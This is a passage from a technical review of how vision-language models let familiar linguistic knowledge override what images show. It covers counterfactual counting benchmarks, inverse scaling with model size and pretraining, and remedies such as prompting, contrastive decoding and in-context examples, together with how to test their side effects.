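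In those layers they learned a single direction that controls whether the model follows the image or its prior knowledge. At the last token, they set the activations' value along this direction to one fixed number to favour the image and another to favour prior knowledge, leaving everything else unchanged. This also worked in the original models, even without an instruction in the prompt, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than an effect in the fine-tuned models alone. But the researchers trained the direction to change the answer, so its success shows that it can control a model's choice, not that a wrong value along it causes ordinary overrides. To help test that connection, researchers could measure the value before the model answers and compare counterfactual images it gets right with those it gets wrong.

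## Testing whether the effect grows with language pretraining

The longer a language model trains on text, the more often it processes "four legs" near "dog". Longer pretraining might therefore make the familiar answer harder for an image to override. It might also make the model better at using what an image shows, so the net effect is hard to predict. Most of the evidence compares small models with large ones, which doesn't isolate the effect of longer pretraining.

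### Four things called scale

- *Parameter count* is the number of adjustable values in a model. More parameters let it memorise more of the same text.
- *Amount of text pretraining* is the number of tokens the language backbone learned from before it was joined to a vision encoder.
- *Backbone quality* is how well the backbone reasons and follows instructions. It depends on the choice of text and on later fine-tuning as well as on the amount of text.
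- *Amount of image-text training* is the number of examples from which the combined model learned to connect pictures with words.

Small and large versions of a model usually differ in several ways, but they may have been pretrained on the same amount of text. The Qwen3 report, for example, gives a single token count for the backbones of Qwen3-VL. If every size learned from the same text, comparing them tests how much a model can memorise rather than the effect of more text.

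### An experiment that would isolate the amount of text

Researchers could isolate text pretraining by building several vision-language models that differ only in how long their backbones had trained:

1. Take one language model and collect snapshots of it from different points in its text pretraining, for example after 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens.
2. Ask each snapshot the test questions without images, and record how strongly it prefers the familiar answer to the correct one.
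3. Join each snapshot to the same vision encoder and train all the combined models on the same image-text data, in the same order.
4. Test them on factual and counterfactual images, and on neutral images of objects with no usual number of parts.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

If text pretraining strengthens the override, the bias rate should rise from one snapshot to the next along with the text-only preference. Accuracy on the neutral images should hold steady or improve. If it fell, the bias rate might be rising because the later models are worse at counting.

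Two details of training could distort the comparison. Pretraining usually ends with a phase of progressively smaller weight updates, which early snapshots have not had, so each snapshot should get the same final phase. Image-text training can also change the backbone. Running the experiment with the backbone frozen and again with it trainable would show how much of the original association survives this training.

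A harder problem is that a snapshot with more training is also a better language model. In a deliberately simple sketch, a model's preference after it receives the image is

D = L − V

L is the logarithm of the familiar answer's probability divided by the correct answer's, given the words alone, and V is the support that the image adds for the correct answer. The model gives the familiar answer when D = L − V is above zero. Suppose an early snapshot has L = 2 and V = 3, so that D is −1 and the model answers correctly. If training on more text raises L to 4 and V only to 3.5, D becomes 0.5 and the model gives the familiar answer. If the better backbone also uses the image more effectively and V rises to 6, D falls to −2, and the override becomes less likely even though the association has grown stronger.

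To separate the effect of repetition from that of general language ability, researchers could invent a proverb and train two copies of a model on nearly identical text, with the proverb appearing 10 times in one version and 1,000 times in the other. They would then give both copies the same image-text training and have them transcribe a sign showing the proverb with its last word changed. Both copies should have about the same general language ability, so if they differed in how often they wrote the original last word, repetition would be the likely cause.

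No published study appears to have run either experiment. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) comes closest in method. It reports more than 100 controlled experiments that follow models of five sizes from text pretraining to multimodal fine-tuning, with different kinds and mixtures of text. However, its "visual priors" are useful knowledge about the visual world that a model picks up from text alone, not the linguistic priors that mislead a model.

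The study divides this knowledge into a perception part and a reasoning part, which grow differently and come from different sources. The reasoning part comes mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, keeps growing with scale and carries over to questions about images. In terms of the sketch, this is a reason to expect more text of the right kind to raise both V and L. But we can't infer from better visual reasoning on ordinary tasks how a model will respond when an image contradicts a familiar answer. Testing models built in this way on counterfactual images would require only a small change to the experiment described above.

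### Memo Trap

The text-only evidence is older and more direct. It begins with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. One of them, Memo Trap, contains 936 items like this one:

> Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow

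The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "heavy" and "fonder" instead of letting it write freely, so guessing would be right half the time. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

Most model families did steadily worse on Memo Trap as the models got larger. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM deviated slightly from this pattern, but both started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

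The scoring may slightly understate the models' performance, because a sentence that continues with "fonder" can still end with "heavy", as in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase grow heavy". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a full stop to the options, which their printed example already has. It seems unlikely that many models would have written such sentences, and the problem doesn't obviously explain why larger models did worse.

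The more serious limitation is that "larger" in this study means more training compute, which can come from more parameters or more text. At least some of the effect can also come from fine-tuning, which happens after pretraining. In Resisting Correction, another winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence that contains a small mistake, such as a typo or a changed word in a famous quotation. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and the trend was stronger in two model families that had been fine-tuned to act as assistants.

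Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, separated the effect of more training text from the effect of more parameters. They used snapshots saved during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, to test whether performance on particular tasks fell as training continued. The 12-billion-parameter model got worse at eight tasks, including Memo Trap. On Memo Trap and four of the others, additional training hurt larger models more than smaller ones.

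This is the best evidence that more text pretraining can make a familiar phrase more likely to override an instruction, because model size stays fixed while the amount of training text grows. It also suggests that model size and the amount of text reinforce each other's effects, as they would if larger models memorised more from the same additional text. However, the study was exploratory, and the Pythia models are small by current standards. The phrase also conflicts with a typed instruction rather than an image, so the results can't reflect any improvement in the use of images as the language backbone improves.

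### Curves that turn upward

Performance that falls as models grow may improve again at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. Performance on six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap, first fell with size and then rose. It kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

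Wei and colleagues speculate that a small model guesses because it can neither follow the instruction in Memo Trap nor recall the proverb. In their account, a medium-sized model recalls the proverb and gives its usual ending instead of the one the instruction requires, while a large model knows the proverb but can also follow the instruction. The same pattern could appear with images if a model learned what dogs usually look like before it learned to count their legs reliably.

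McKenzie and colleagues, who include the same PaLM results, describe the recovery on Memo Trap as a slight uptick, and the largest model still scored below chance. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the largest model was still not clearly better than the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning helped every version with at least 8 billion parameters, although the largest then scored slightly lower than the second largest.

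At the left end of the curve, Wei and colleagues added a model with one billion parameters that had trained on only 40 billion tokens. It differs from the others in the amount of training text as well as in size, so the curve doesn't clearly separate the effects of the two.

Reasoning models can also be scaled by increasing the computation spent on each answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long three such models reasoned before answering Memo Trap questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned longer. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning switched on than without it, and lengthening the reasoning made little further difference.

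These results may be consistent with each other. Claude's drop came between no extended reasoning and some, and the OpenAI models had no setting that turned reasoning off, so nobody could observe whether they would have shown the same drop. Gema and colleagues conclude that the failures caused by longer reasoning differ from those caused by more training, since most of the contest's tasks showed flat or rising performance. The study doesn't test whether more pretraining makes Memo Trap harder, because each model's pretraining stayed the same. It does show that a model can fail the task more or less often depending on how it is run, even though its learned associations stay the same.

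### Larger models in VLMBias

With images, Vo and colleagues expect more knowledge to produce more bias, but Fang and colleagues expect the failure to be harder to find in stronger models.

Vo and colleagues compared small and large versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, on VLMBias. The larger versions had bias rates about 1.26 times those of the smaller ones. A separate experiment on models trained to point at objects included two sizes of Molmo, and the larger had the lower bias rate. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. "Familiar objects" again means the five domains other than illusions and patterned grids.

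| Model | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other errors | Familiar share of errors | Accuracy on familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 12.15% | 58.96% | 28.89% | 67% | 6.2% |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 13.60% | 72.31% | 14.09% | 84% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.62% | 52.56% | 30.82% | 63% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.87% | 67.94% | 18.19% | 79% | 4.8% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 38.39% | 32.80% | 28.81% | 53% | 42.0% |
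| Molmo 72B | 36.39% | 23.92% | 39.69% | 38% | 36.9% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly with model size for Pixtral and fell for Qwen. Pixtral's gain came largely from the invented patterned grids, where its accuracy rose from 2.99% to 18.45%. On familiar objects, the larger model was less accurate in both families, which is somewhat stronger evidence for inverse scaling than the overall scores.

But in the larger models, the additional familiar answers mostly replaced other wrong answers rather than correct ones. Pixtral's bias rate rose by 13 points while its other errors fell by 15. Qwen's bias rate rose by 15 points, its other errors fell by 13 and its accuracy fell by 3.

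That could happen without any change in how the models weigh words against images. A small model that can't identify a xiangqi board has no familiar number of pieces to fall back on, so its wrong answers are scattered. A large model that has learned about the game but can't count the pieces will answer with the usual number. The bias rate then rises because the larger model has learned more, although neither model had a correct count to override. Restricting the comparison to items where both models have learned the familiar answer and can report the decisive detail would rule out this explanation.

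The Molmo results show how much image-text training can matter. Molmo 72B has about a third the bias rate of Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a model of the same nominal size. Its developers trained it to mark the location of objects, which helps with counting. Molmo 72B's lower bias rate does not mean that it counted better, because it was less accurate than the smaller Molmo and made more errors of other kinds.

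Vo and colleagues also compare open models with closed ones. The four Pixtral and Qwen models had an average bias rate of 62.94%, compared with 75.70% for the five closed models in the main test. They attribute the gap to the open models being smaller and so containing less knowledge. Their later results do not fit this explanation well, because GPT-5 (57.36%) and Grok 4 (54.32%) both had lower bias rates than the open-model average. The sizes of the closed models are not public, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether bias rises or falls with scale.

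### Larger models in CounterCount

CounterCount mostly found the opposite trend. Alzahrani and colleagues tested three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, from about 2 to 32 billion parameters. In every family except Gemma 3, the larger models were more accurate on counterfactual images and gave the familiar count less often. The larger Gemma 3 models were less accurate and had a higher bias rate.

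The largest Qwen3-VL model tested is eight times the size of the smallest, and the ratio is about ten for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, so the range of sizes does not explain the disagreement with VLMBias. The models in CounterCount are mostly newer than those in VLMBias, and their developers may have improved the image-text training.

The images may also matter. Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL got almost none of the VLMBias animals right at either size. If a model can't get a usable count from a picture, a larger backbone can only make its guess more confident. The changes in CounterCount are often more obvious, so a better model can gain more from looking at the image. This would fit the sketch above, with V growing only where the model can get the evidence from the image.

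Gemma 3 was tested on the same images and questions, so whatever made its larger versions worse must lie in the models. The cause could be the training text, the fine-tuning or the image-text training, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Arrows that point the wrong way

In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026) tested familiar relations instead of familiar numbers. Programmers use UML class diagrams to show how the parts of a program relate. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" can mean that a dog is a kind of animal. Reversing the arrow makes it mean that an animal is a kind of dog, and a model that relies on the names will miss the change.

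Each reversed diagram was paired with one that had the same names, layout and question but the usual arrow. A third version replaced the names with their initials, to test whether a model could read arrows without familiar names to go by. The models could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and "unknown" counted as wrong. A harder set added another class and reversed both arrows.

| Models | Usual arrow | Reversed arrow | Gap in points | Three classes, both arrows reversed |
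|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, mean of four sizes | 79.04% | 52.60% | 26.44 | 30.28% |
| InternVL3.5, mean of four sizes | 59.15% | 18.63% | 40.52 | 17.36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97.95% | 87.95% | 10.00 | 65.41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.73% | 91.10% | −0.37 | 86.05% |

Model size had opposite effects in the two open families. On the reversed two-class diagrams, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 58.55 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter version. In InternVL3.5, the 2-billion-parameter version beat all the larger ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the InternVL3.5 result to the family's weak vision, not to the strength of its priors.

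The averages support them. Reversing the arrow changes the correct answer from "true" to "false" or from "false" to "true". A model that ignored the arrow would give the same answer to both diagrams and be right about one of them, or neither if it answered "unknown", so its two accuracies would add up to at most 100%. For InternVL3.5 they add up to 78%, so on average these models may not have been using the arrow at all. The sum is 132% for Qwen3 and 182% for GPT-5.4.

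The 40-point gap for InternVL3.5 is therefore poor evidence of an override, because an override requires that the models can read the evidence, and these models don't seem able to. A small model can also outscore a larger one without reading the diagrams any better. Among models that can't read the arrow, the one with the weakest expectations about dogs and animals will do best on reversed diagrams, because it answers "true" less often.

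Qwen3's gain is more likely to reflect better use of the picture than weaker priors, because its larger backbones probably know at least as well as the smaller ones that a dog is an animal. A text-only query for each size would settle this. Size also did not solve the problem on harder diagrams. Qwen3 averaged only 30% when there were three classes, and Cheng and colleagues describe the benefit of scale as limited and dependent on the model family.

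Averaged over the open models, the gap was about 51 points for aggregation and inheritance, 24 for composition and 8 for dependency. Cheng and colleagues interpret the larger gaps as the effect of stronger priors, but they infer the strength of a prior partly from accuracy on the usual diagrams, where reading the arrow also helps. They also point out that accuracy on dependency was low to begin with, which left less room for a drop. Neither this study nor FaithC4, where the order of the text-recognition systems did not reliably follow the presumed strength of their priors, measured that strength directly.

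### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for inverse scaling without creating conflicts between words and images. They tested 19 open models from four families on eight standard benchmarks, with 29,386 questions per model. Within each family, they compared every pair of model sizes on each type of question. They counted a pair as inverse scaling if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one, out of at least 20.

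They found 375 cases of inverse scaling in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model did better in about three quarters of all comparisons. Only nine of the 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in a family met the criterion. Inverse scaling is therefore uncommon on these benchmarks, and it often appears between neighbouring sizes instead of growing steadily across a family.

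Some of the cases are probably due to chance. Only 133 of the 375 passed a conventional significance test, even before correction for the thousands of comparisons. The largest differences are harder to attribute to chance. On 150 jigsaw puzzles, Qwen3-VL 4B solved 45 that the 30-billion-parameter version failed, while the reverse happened nine times.

Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of size in this example, because the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4B model. But the ordinary 32B version also scored 22 points below the 4B model on the puzzles, and 193 cases remained when Saxena and colleagues excluded every mixture-of-experts model.

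None of this isolates the effect of linguistic priors. Questions about fitting a jigsaw piece or comparing two views of a room have no stock answer in language. Where a question does have one, the benchmark doesn't pick images that contradict it, and the scoring doesn't record whether a wrong answer was the stock one. A model with strong priors may even score higher, because the stock answer is often correct. Saxena and colleagues list several possible causes, including tempting wrong options and differences in training data, and do not claim to have established any of them.

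Their results still show why these tests need to control for ordinary counting ability. They point out that in the Qwen3-VL developers' own report, accuracy on CountBench, a test of ordinary counting, falls from 88.4% to 84.9% and then 80.5% as the model grows from 2 to 4 and 8 billion parameters. If a model family showed the same decline on counterfactual images, a tester might blame a stronger prior when the larger models were just worse at counting. On CounterCount, Qwen3-VL improved from 4 to 8 billion parameters even though its CountBench accuracy fell, so better general counting probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

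Prompting can also change the result. Saxena and colleagues repeated the comparisons with an instruction to reason step by step. Only 96 of the 375 cases still met the criterion, and in 101 the larger model moved ahead. But the gap often closed because the smaller model got worse, losing accuracy in 251 cases. A comparison of model sizes should therefore report both scores, not just the difference.

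### What size comparisons can show

Comparing sizes is a reasonable way to choose a model, because it can show whether a larger version gives the familiar answer less often on the kind of image the user cares about. In the results so far, the bias rate does not always rise with size (Molmo and most of the CounterCount families are exceptions) or always fall (Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 are exceptions).

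Comparing model sizes within a family gives only weak evidence about the effect of language pretraining. Saxena and colleagues note that models with the same name can differ in vision encoder, training data and fine-tuning, and they call for a study that trains several sizes with one fully published recipe. Such a study would isolate the effect of parameter count, but it would show what more text does only if it also varied the number of training tokens at each size.

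A flat trend would not rule out an effect of pretraining. More text could strengthen a model's preference for the familiar answer and improve its use of images by the same amount, leaving the bias rate unchanged. This is one reason to measure every model's text-only preference. If that preference grows while the bias rate stays flat, the larger models are probably making better use of the evidence, but the stronger association may still cause errors when an image is unclear.

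Testers who have only finished models can also limit the comparison to items on which models of every size can give the familiar answer and report the decisive detail. This keeps a small model from appearing less biased just because it never learned the familiar answer. A higher bias rate in larger models on those items would link the failure to the strength of the prior. Attributing it to the amount of text would still require checkpoints saved during pretraining, like Pythia's, but with a vision encoder attached.

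## Reducing the effect and checking what the remedy costs

Users can't change the text a finished model was trained on, but they can change the prompt. With an open model, they can also change how words are selected from its predictions, or train it further.

### Instructions and warnings

Vo and colleagues tried two general instructions on VLMBias. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what the image shows raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking them instead to double-check their answer, which takes a second reply, raised it to 19.75%. The double-check added 4.20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.36 for o4-mini, less than the variation of about 0.7 points between o4-mini's repeated runs. A more specific instruction, to locate each leg and then count them one by one, raised accuracy on the animals from 2.12% to only 2.80%.

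Alzahrani and colleagues used a more specific warning in CounterCount: "Some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic." They also told the models to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, the bias rate fell by 4.8 points, and accuracy on factual images barely changed.

The two studies found similar gains, though they describe their results differently. The warning may have worked slightly better because it raised the possibility of unusual counts. The hint in VLMBias that a particular animal had an unusual number of legs helped much more, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals from 23.81% to 60.81% when added to a prompt that already contained examples. But someone who can give that hint already knows the picture is unusual. Giving it with every picture might lead the model to report a fifth leg on an ordinary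 dog.

Stating the familiar answer in the question can also help. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs edited to give objects unusual attributes, such as a squirrel with quills. Some questions first state what is normal, for example that squirrel fur is soft and grey. The researchers meant this to mislead the models, but accuracy on these questions was 78.1%, compared with 67.7% on direct questions. They suggest that the reminder makes models more careful. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the answer key for the squirrel question seems to accept almost any description that doesn't resemble "soft and grey".

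### Longer reasoning

In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned at greater length and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The models determined how long to reason, so this is a correlation between answers to different questions. Accuracy also differed widely between domains, so the peak may partly reflect which questions led to reasoning of that length. OpenAI's o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

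Switching reasoning on and off for the same questions is a better test. In CounterCount, the average gain was 3.8 points with answer options and 4.6 without. CounterCount also changed how the models sampled words and ran the test only once, so the exact gains are uncertain.

ReactBench compared ordinary prompts with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The averages below cover the 11 open models tested both ways.

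| Task | Average change with reasoning | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an altered attribute | +4.3 points | 9 |
| Noticing that a usual companion object is missing | −0.5 points | 5 |
| Finding the difference between two images | −5.6 points | 2 |
| Counting many similar objects | −7.1 points | 0 |

Reasoning helped on the task closest to a familiar pairing and hurt on tasks that depend on close inspection. Part of the drop in counting performance may come from the 1,024-token response limit, which a model could exceed by listing objects one by one.

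Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to classify the wrong answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. In about half of the errors on altered attributes, the multimodal model stated the usual attribute without examining the picture. In another third, it looked at the object but described it as it usually appears. In 13.2% of the errors (about 6% of all step-by-step answers on this task), it noted the odd detail but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

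In one example, a model's reasoning described a sink as metallic, "likely stainless steel", and "not white ceramic", but its final answer was white ceramic. Such a response is unusually good evidence of an override because the decisive detail appears in the model's own output. This example is weaker because the question was whether the sink was "white ceramic or microscopic", and the model may have chosen the less absurd of two wrong options. Comparing the reasoning with the final answer would catch some of these errors with little extra work.

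### Image tools

A model with image tools can crop a picture or zoom in before it answers. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini with these tools through the ChatGPT interface and compared it with the version without tools on the largest images. Accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. The model used its tools on 29.66% of the questions and averaged 51.59% accuracy on those.

The researchers conclude that the tools are highly effective when the model uses them. But the model may have used them mostly on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. The animal results are less encouraging. Going by the published percentages, o4-mini used tools on 72 of the 182 questions about legs and answered six of those correctly. It got none of the other 110 right, so the tools may have helped a little, but it still gave the familiar answer to 79% of the questions on which it used them. The researchers' own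 cropping had helped more, so part of the problem may be that the model doesn't crop the right area or doesn't count what it finds there.

### Examples in the prompt

Showing a model examples of unusual animals helped GPT-4.1 but barely helped o4-mini, although Vo and colleagues report that such examples do not help. With one normal and one five-legged example but no hint, accuracy rose by 15.75 points for GPT-4.1 and by 1.66 points for o4-mini, whose reasoning sometimes contradicted the labels. Describing the labels as verified made little difference to either model.

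*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) found larger gains with more examples. Its test covers five tasks, with 650 factual and 510 counterfactual images. Where possible, the researchers balanced the examples so that every answer appeared equally often and half the images were counterfactual. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when two sizes of Qwen3-VL received 16 examples.

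| Task | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, factual | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position relative to another object | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

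The published totals for the 32B model don't quite agree. Since 44% of the images are counterfactual, the bottom row implies an overall gain of about 6 points, but the study reports 9.7. The direction of the result is not in doubt, because four other model families of similar size gained between 11.5 and 30.3 points overall.

Several differences between the studies could explain why VLMBias found less:

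- *Number of examples.* VLMBias used two. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32.
- *Answers shown.* The VLMBias examples had four and five legs, but 23 of its 91 animals were birds with three. The later study's examples covered the possible answers more evenly.
- *The model.* The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained much less than the larger ones. Shuffling the labels on the examples barely affected small models, so they probably made little use of what the examples showed. This can't explain o4-mini's result, which may have more to do with its reasoning about the labels.
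- *The number of legs.* In the later study, examples helped less when the correct answer was four or five. Most of the VLMBias animals have five legs.

The researchers interpret the gains as evidence that the models could already see and count the legs but answered from prior knowledge. In support of this, examples did not reliably help with counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where a model has no familiar answer to overcome, and accuracy fell for some of those counts.

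But half of the examples were counterfactual, so a model could also infer that unusual answers are common in this test and give the usual answer less often, whatever the picture shows. The drop of 6 to 7 points in factual counting suggests that this happened to some extent. Repeating the test with mostly factual examples would show how much of the gain depends on the high share of counterfactual ones.

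According to the study, 32 example images also take up much of the prompt, use more memory and delay the answer. Hiding the parts of the image that the model associates with the familiar answer needs no examples, and it raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. However, it requires access to the model's internal activity and a way to identify those parts.

### Contrastive decoding

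Contrastive decoding is meant to subtract the linguistic prior from the model's scores. The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted image or none. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) traces the idea to earlier visual question answering systems that subtracted the scores produced by dummy inputs. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes a version that alters the instruction instead of the image.

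The usual formula is

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the distorted or absent image

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs and the model is choosing between "four" and "five":

1. With the image, "four" scores 2.0 and "five" scores 1.5. The model would answer "four", with a probability of 62%.
2. Without the image, "four" scores 3.0 and "five" scores 0. The words strongly favour "four".
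3. With α = 1, the adjusted score for "four" is 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0, and for "five" it is 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.0.
4. The model now answers "five", with a probability of 88%.

The method works here because the image cut the lead of "four" from 3.0 to 0.5, a shift of 2.5 towards "five". Shin (2026), in *BTS*, derives the general condition that the answer changes only if α times this shift exceeds the remaining lead. In the example, any α above 0.2 is enough. If the model misses the fifth leg and the image causes no shift, no value of α will correct the answer.

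Most versions of contrastive decoding exclude words that are very unlikely given the image, to avoid nonsense. A common setting excludes any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so the method can't correct an answer when the familiar word is more than ten times as likely as the correct one.

The subtraction can also introduce errors. A slightly blurred photograph of an ordinary dog might produce the same scores as in step 1, because the blur made the model less sure of "four". After the subtraction, the model would wrongly answer "five". *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) proposes subtracting the prior only when it conflicts with the prediction from the image, but a blurred picture could produce that conflict too.

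The measured gains are small. Shin tested the method on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The hardest part of the test asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown. There, LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy rose from 83.58% to 84.50% when the comparison used no image, but fell to 80.71% when it used a noisy image. Across three models and three parts of the test, the version without an image never lowered accuracy, and the gain was statistically significant in four of the nine cases. It did not reduce the number of invented objects in captions.

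Shin also cites an analysis by Yin and colleagues, who attribute part of the gains that earlier studies reported on POPE to the choice of baseline. Those studies compared contrastive decoding with randomly sampled answers, but taking the most probable answer would have produced much of the improvement by itself.

These are older models, and an absent object is a different problem from a visible fifth leg, so the results don't show how well contrastive decoding works on counterfactual images. The method also needs access to the model's scores and an extra run for every token, though a run without an image takes relatively little compute.

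### Training

Models trained to point at objects did much better on VLMBias than general-purpose ones. Molmo 7B, Molmo 72B and Moondream 2B averaged 36.02%, compared with 17.05% for the five models in the main test. Moondream scored 74.36% on the animals, although it is very small.

The method of answering may matter as much as the training. For every counting question, Moondream returned a list of locations, and the researchers took the length of the list as its answer. It never wrote a number, so the word "four" could not replace "five". The Molmo models could point or answer directly. When they pointed, accuracy on the animals was 82.78% for the smaller model and 90.11% for the larger, compared with 45.79% and 48.90% overall.

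The Molmo models pointed 63% of the time when the prompt began with "Count" and 39% when it began with "How many". Their average accuracy was 45.29% with the first wording and 29.49% with the second. The difference was only 1.2 points for the five general-purpose models. Users of a model that can point should therefore ask it to count or to mark each part.

Pointing did not help everywhere. Moondream scored 1.79% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids. When Molmo 7B pointed at chess pieces, its accuracy was 7.83%, well below its overall 24.31%. These models also differ from the general-purpose ones in training data and design, so the gap in average accuracy does not isolate the effect of counting practice.

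A more direct approach would be to train a model on counterfactual images. Zhou and colleagues recommend this, but ReactBench doesn't test it. The training would need factual images too, because a model that saw only five-legged dogs could learn to answer "five" for every dog. The test should use subjects and kinds of alteration absent from training, and images from a different editing program. Otherwise, the model might score higher only because it had learned to recognise edited pictures.

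Training against the linguistic prior can also fail. Shin trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to prefer correct answers over its own text-only answers, and accuracy fell on two of the three parts of POPE. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model to follow instructions to use either the image or its prior knowledge. This may be a better aim, since users sometimes want the usual answer.

### Testing for side effects

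The familiar answer is usually correct, so a remedy that simply discourages it will do well on counterfactual images and badly in ordinary use. A tester should run the model with and without the remedy on five kinds of item:

1. *Clear counterfactual images.* Accuracy has to rise. A lower bias rate is not enough, because other errors can replace the familiar answers, as they did when o4-mini received the hint.
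2. *The matching factual images.* Accuracy should not fall.
3. *Unclear factual images,* such as a dog whose legs are partly hidden. If the model has to guess, four is the best guess.
4. *Knowledge questions,* such as how many legs dogs usually have, asked with and without a counterfactual image. Models already tend to report the visible colour when asked for the usual one, and a remedy could make this worse.
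5. *Images of objects with no usual number of parts.* A gain here would mean that the model had become better at counting in general.

Whether a loss on factual images is acceptable depends on how often the model will meet unusual ones. If a remedy adds G points on counterfactual images and costs L points on factual ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of counterfactual images is above

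L / (G + L)

For leg counting with 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered images and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, so the examples reduce total errors only if the share of altered images is above 7.0 / 39.6, or about 18%. The result is the same for the 235B model. The examples might therefore help an inspector who mostly looks at damaged or altered objects, but in a collection of ordinary animal photographs they would cause more errors than they corrected.

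Small losses matter for the same reason. CounterCount's warning raised accuracy on counterfactual images by 4.3 points. If it also lowered accuracy on factual images by half a point, overall accuracy would fall unless more than a tenth of the images were counterfactual. Half a point is about two of the test's 449 different factual images, so detecting such a loss reliably would take a much larger factual set.
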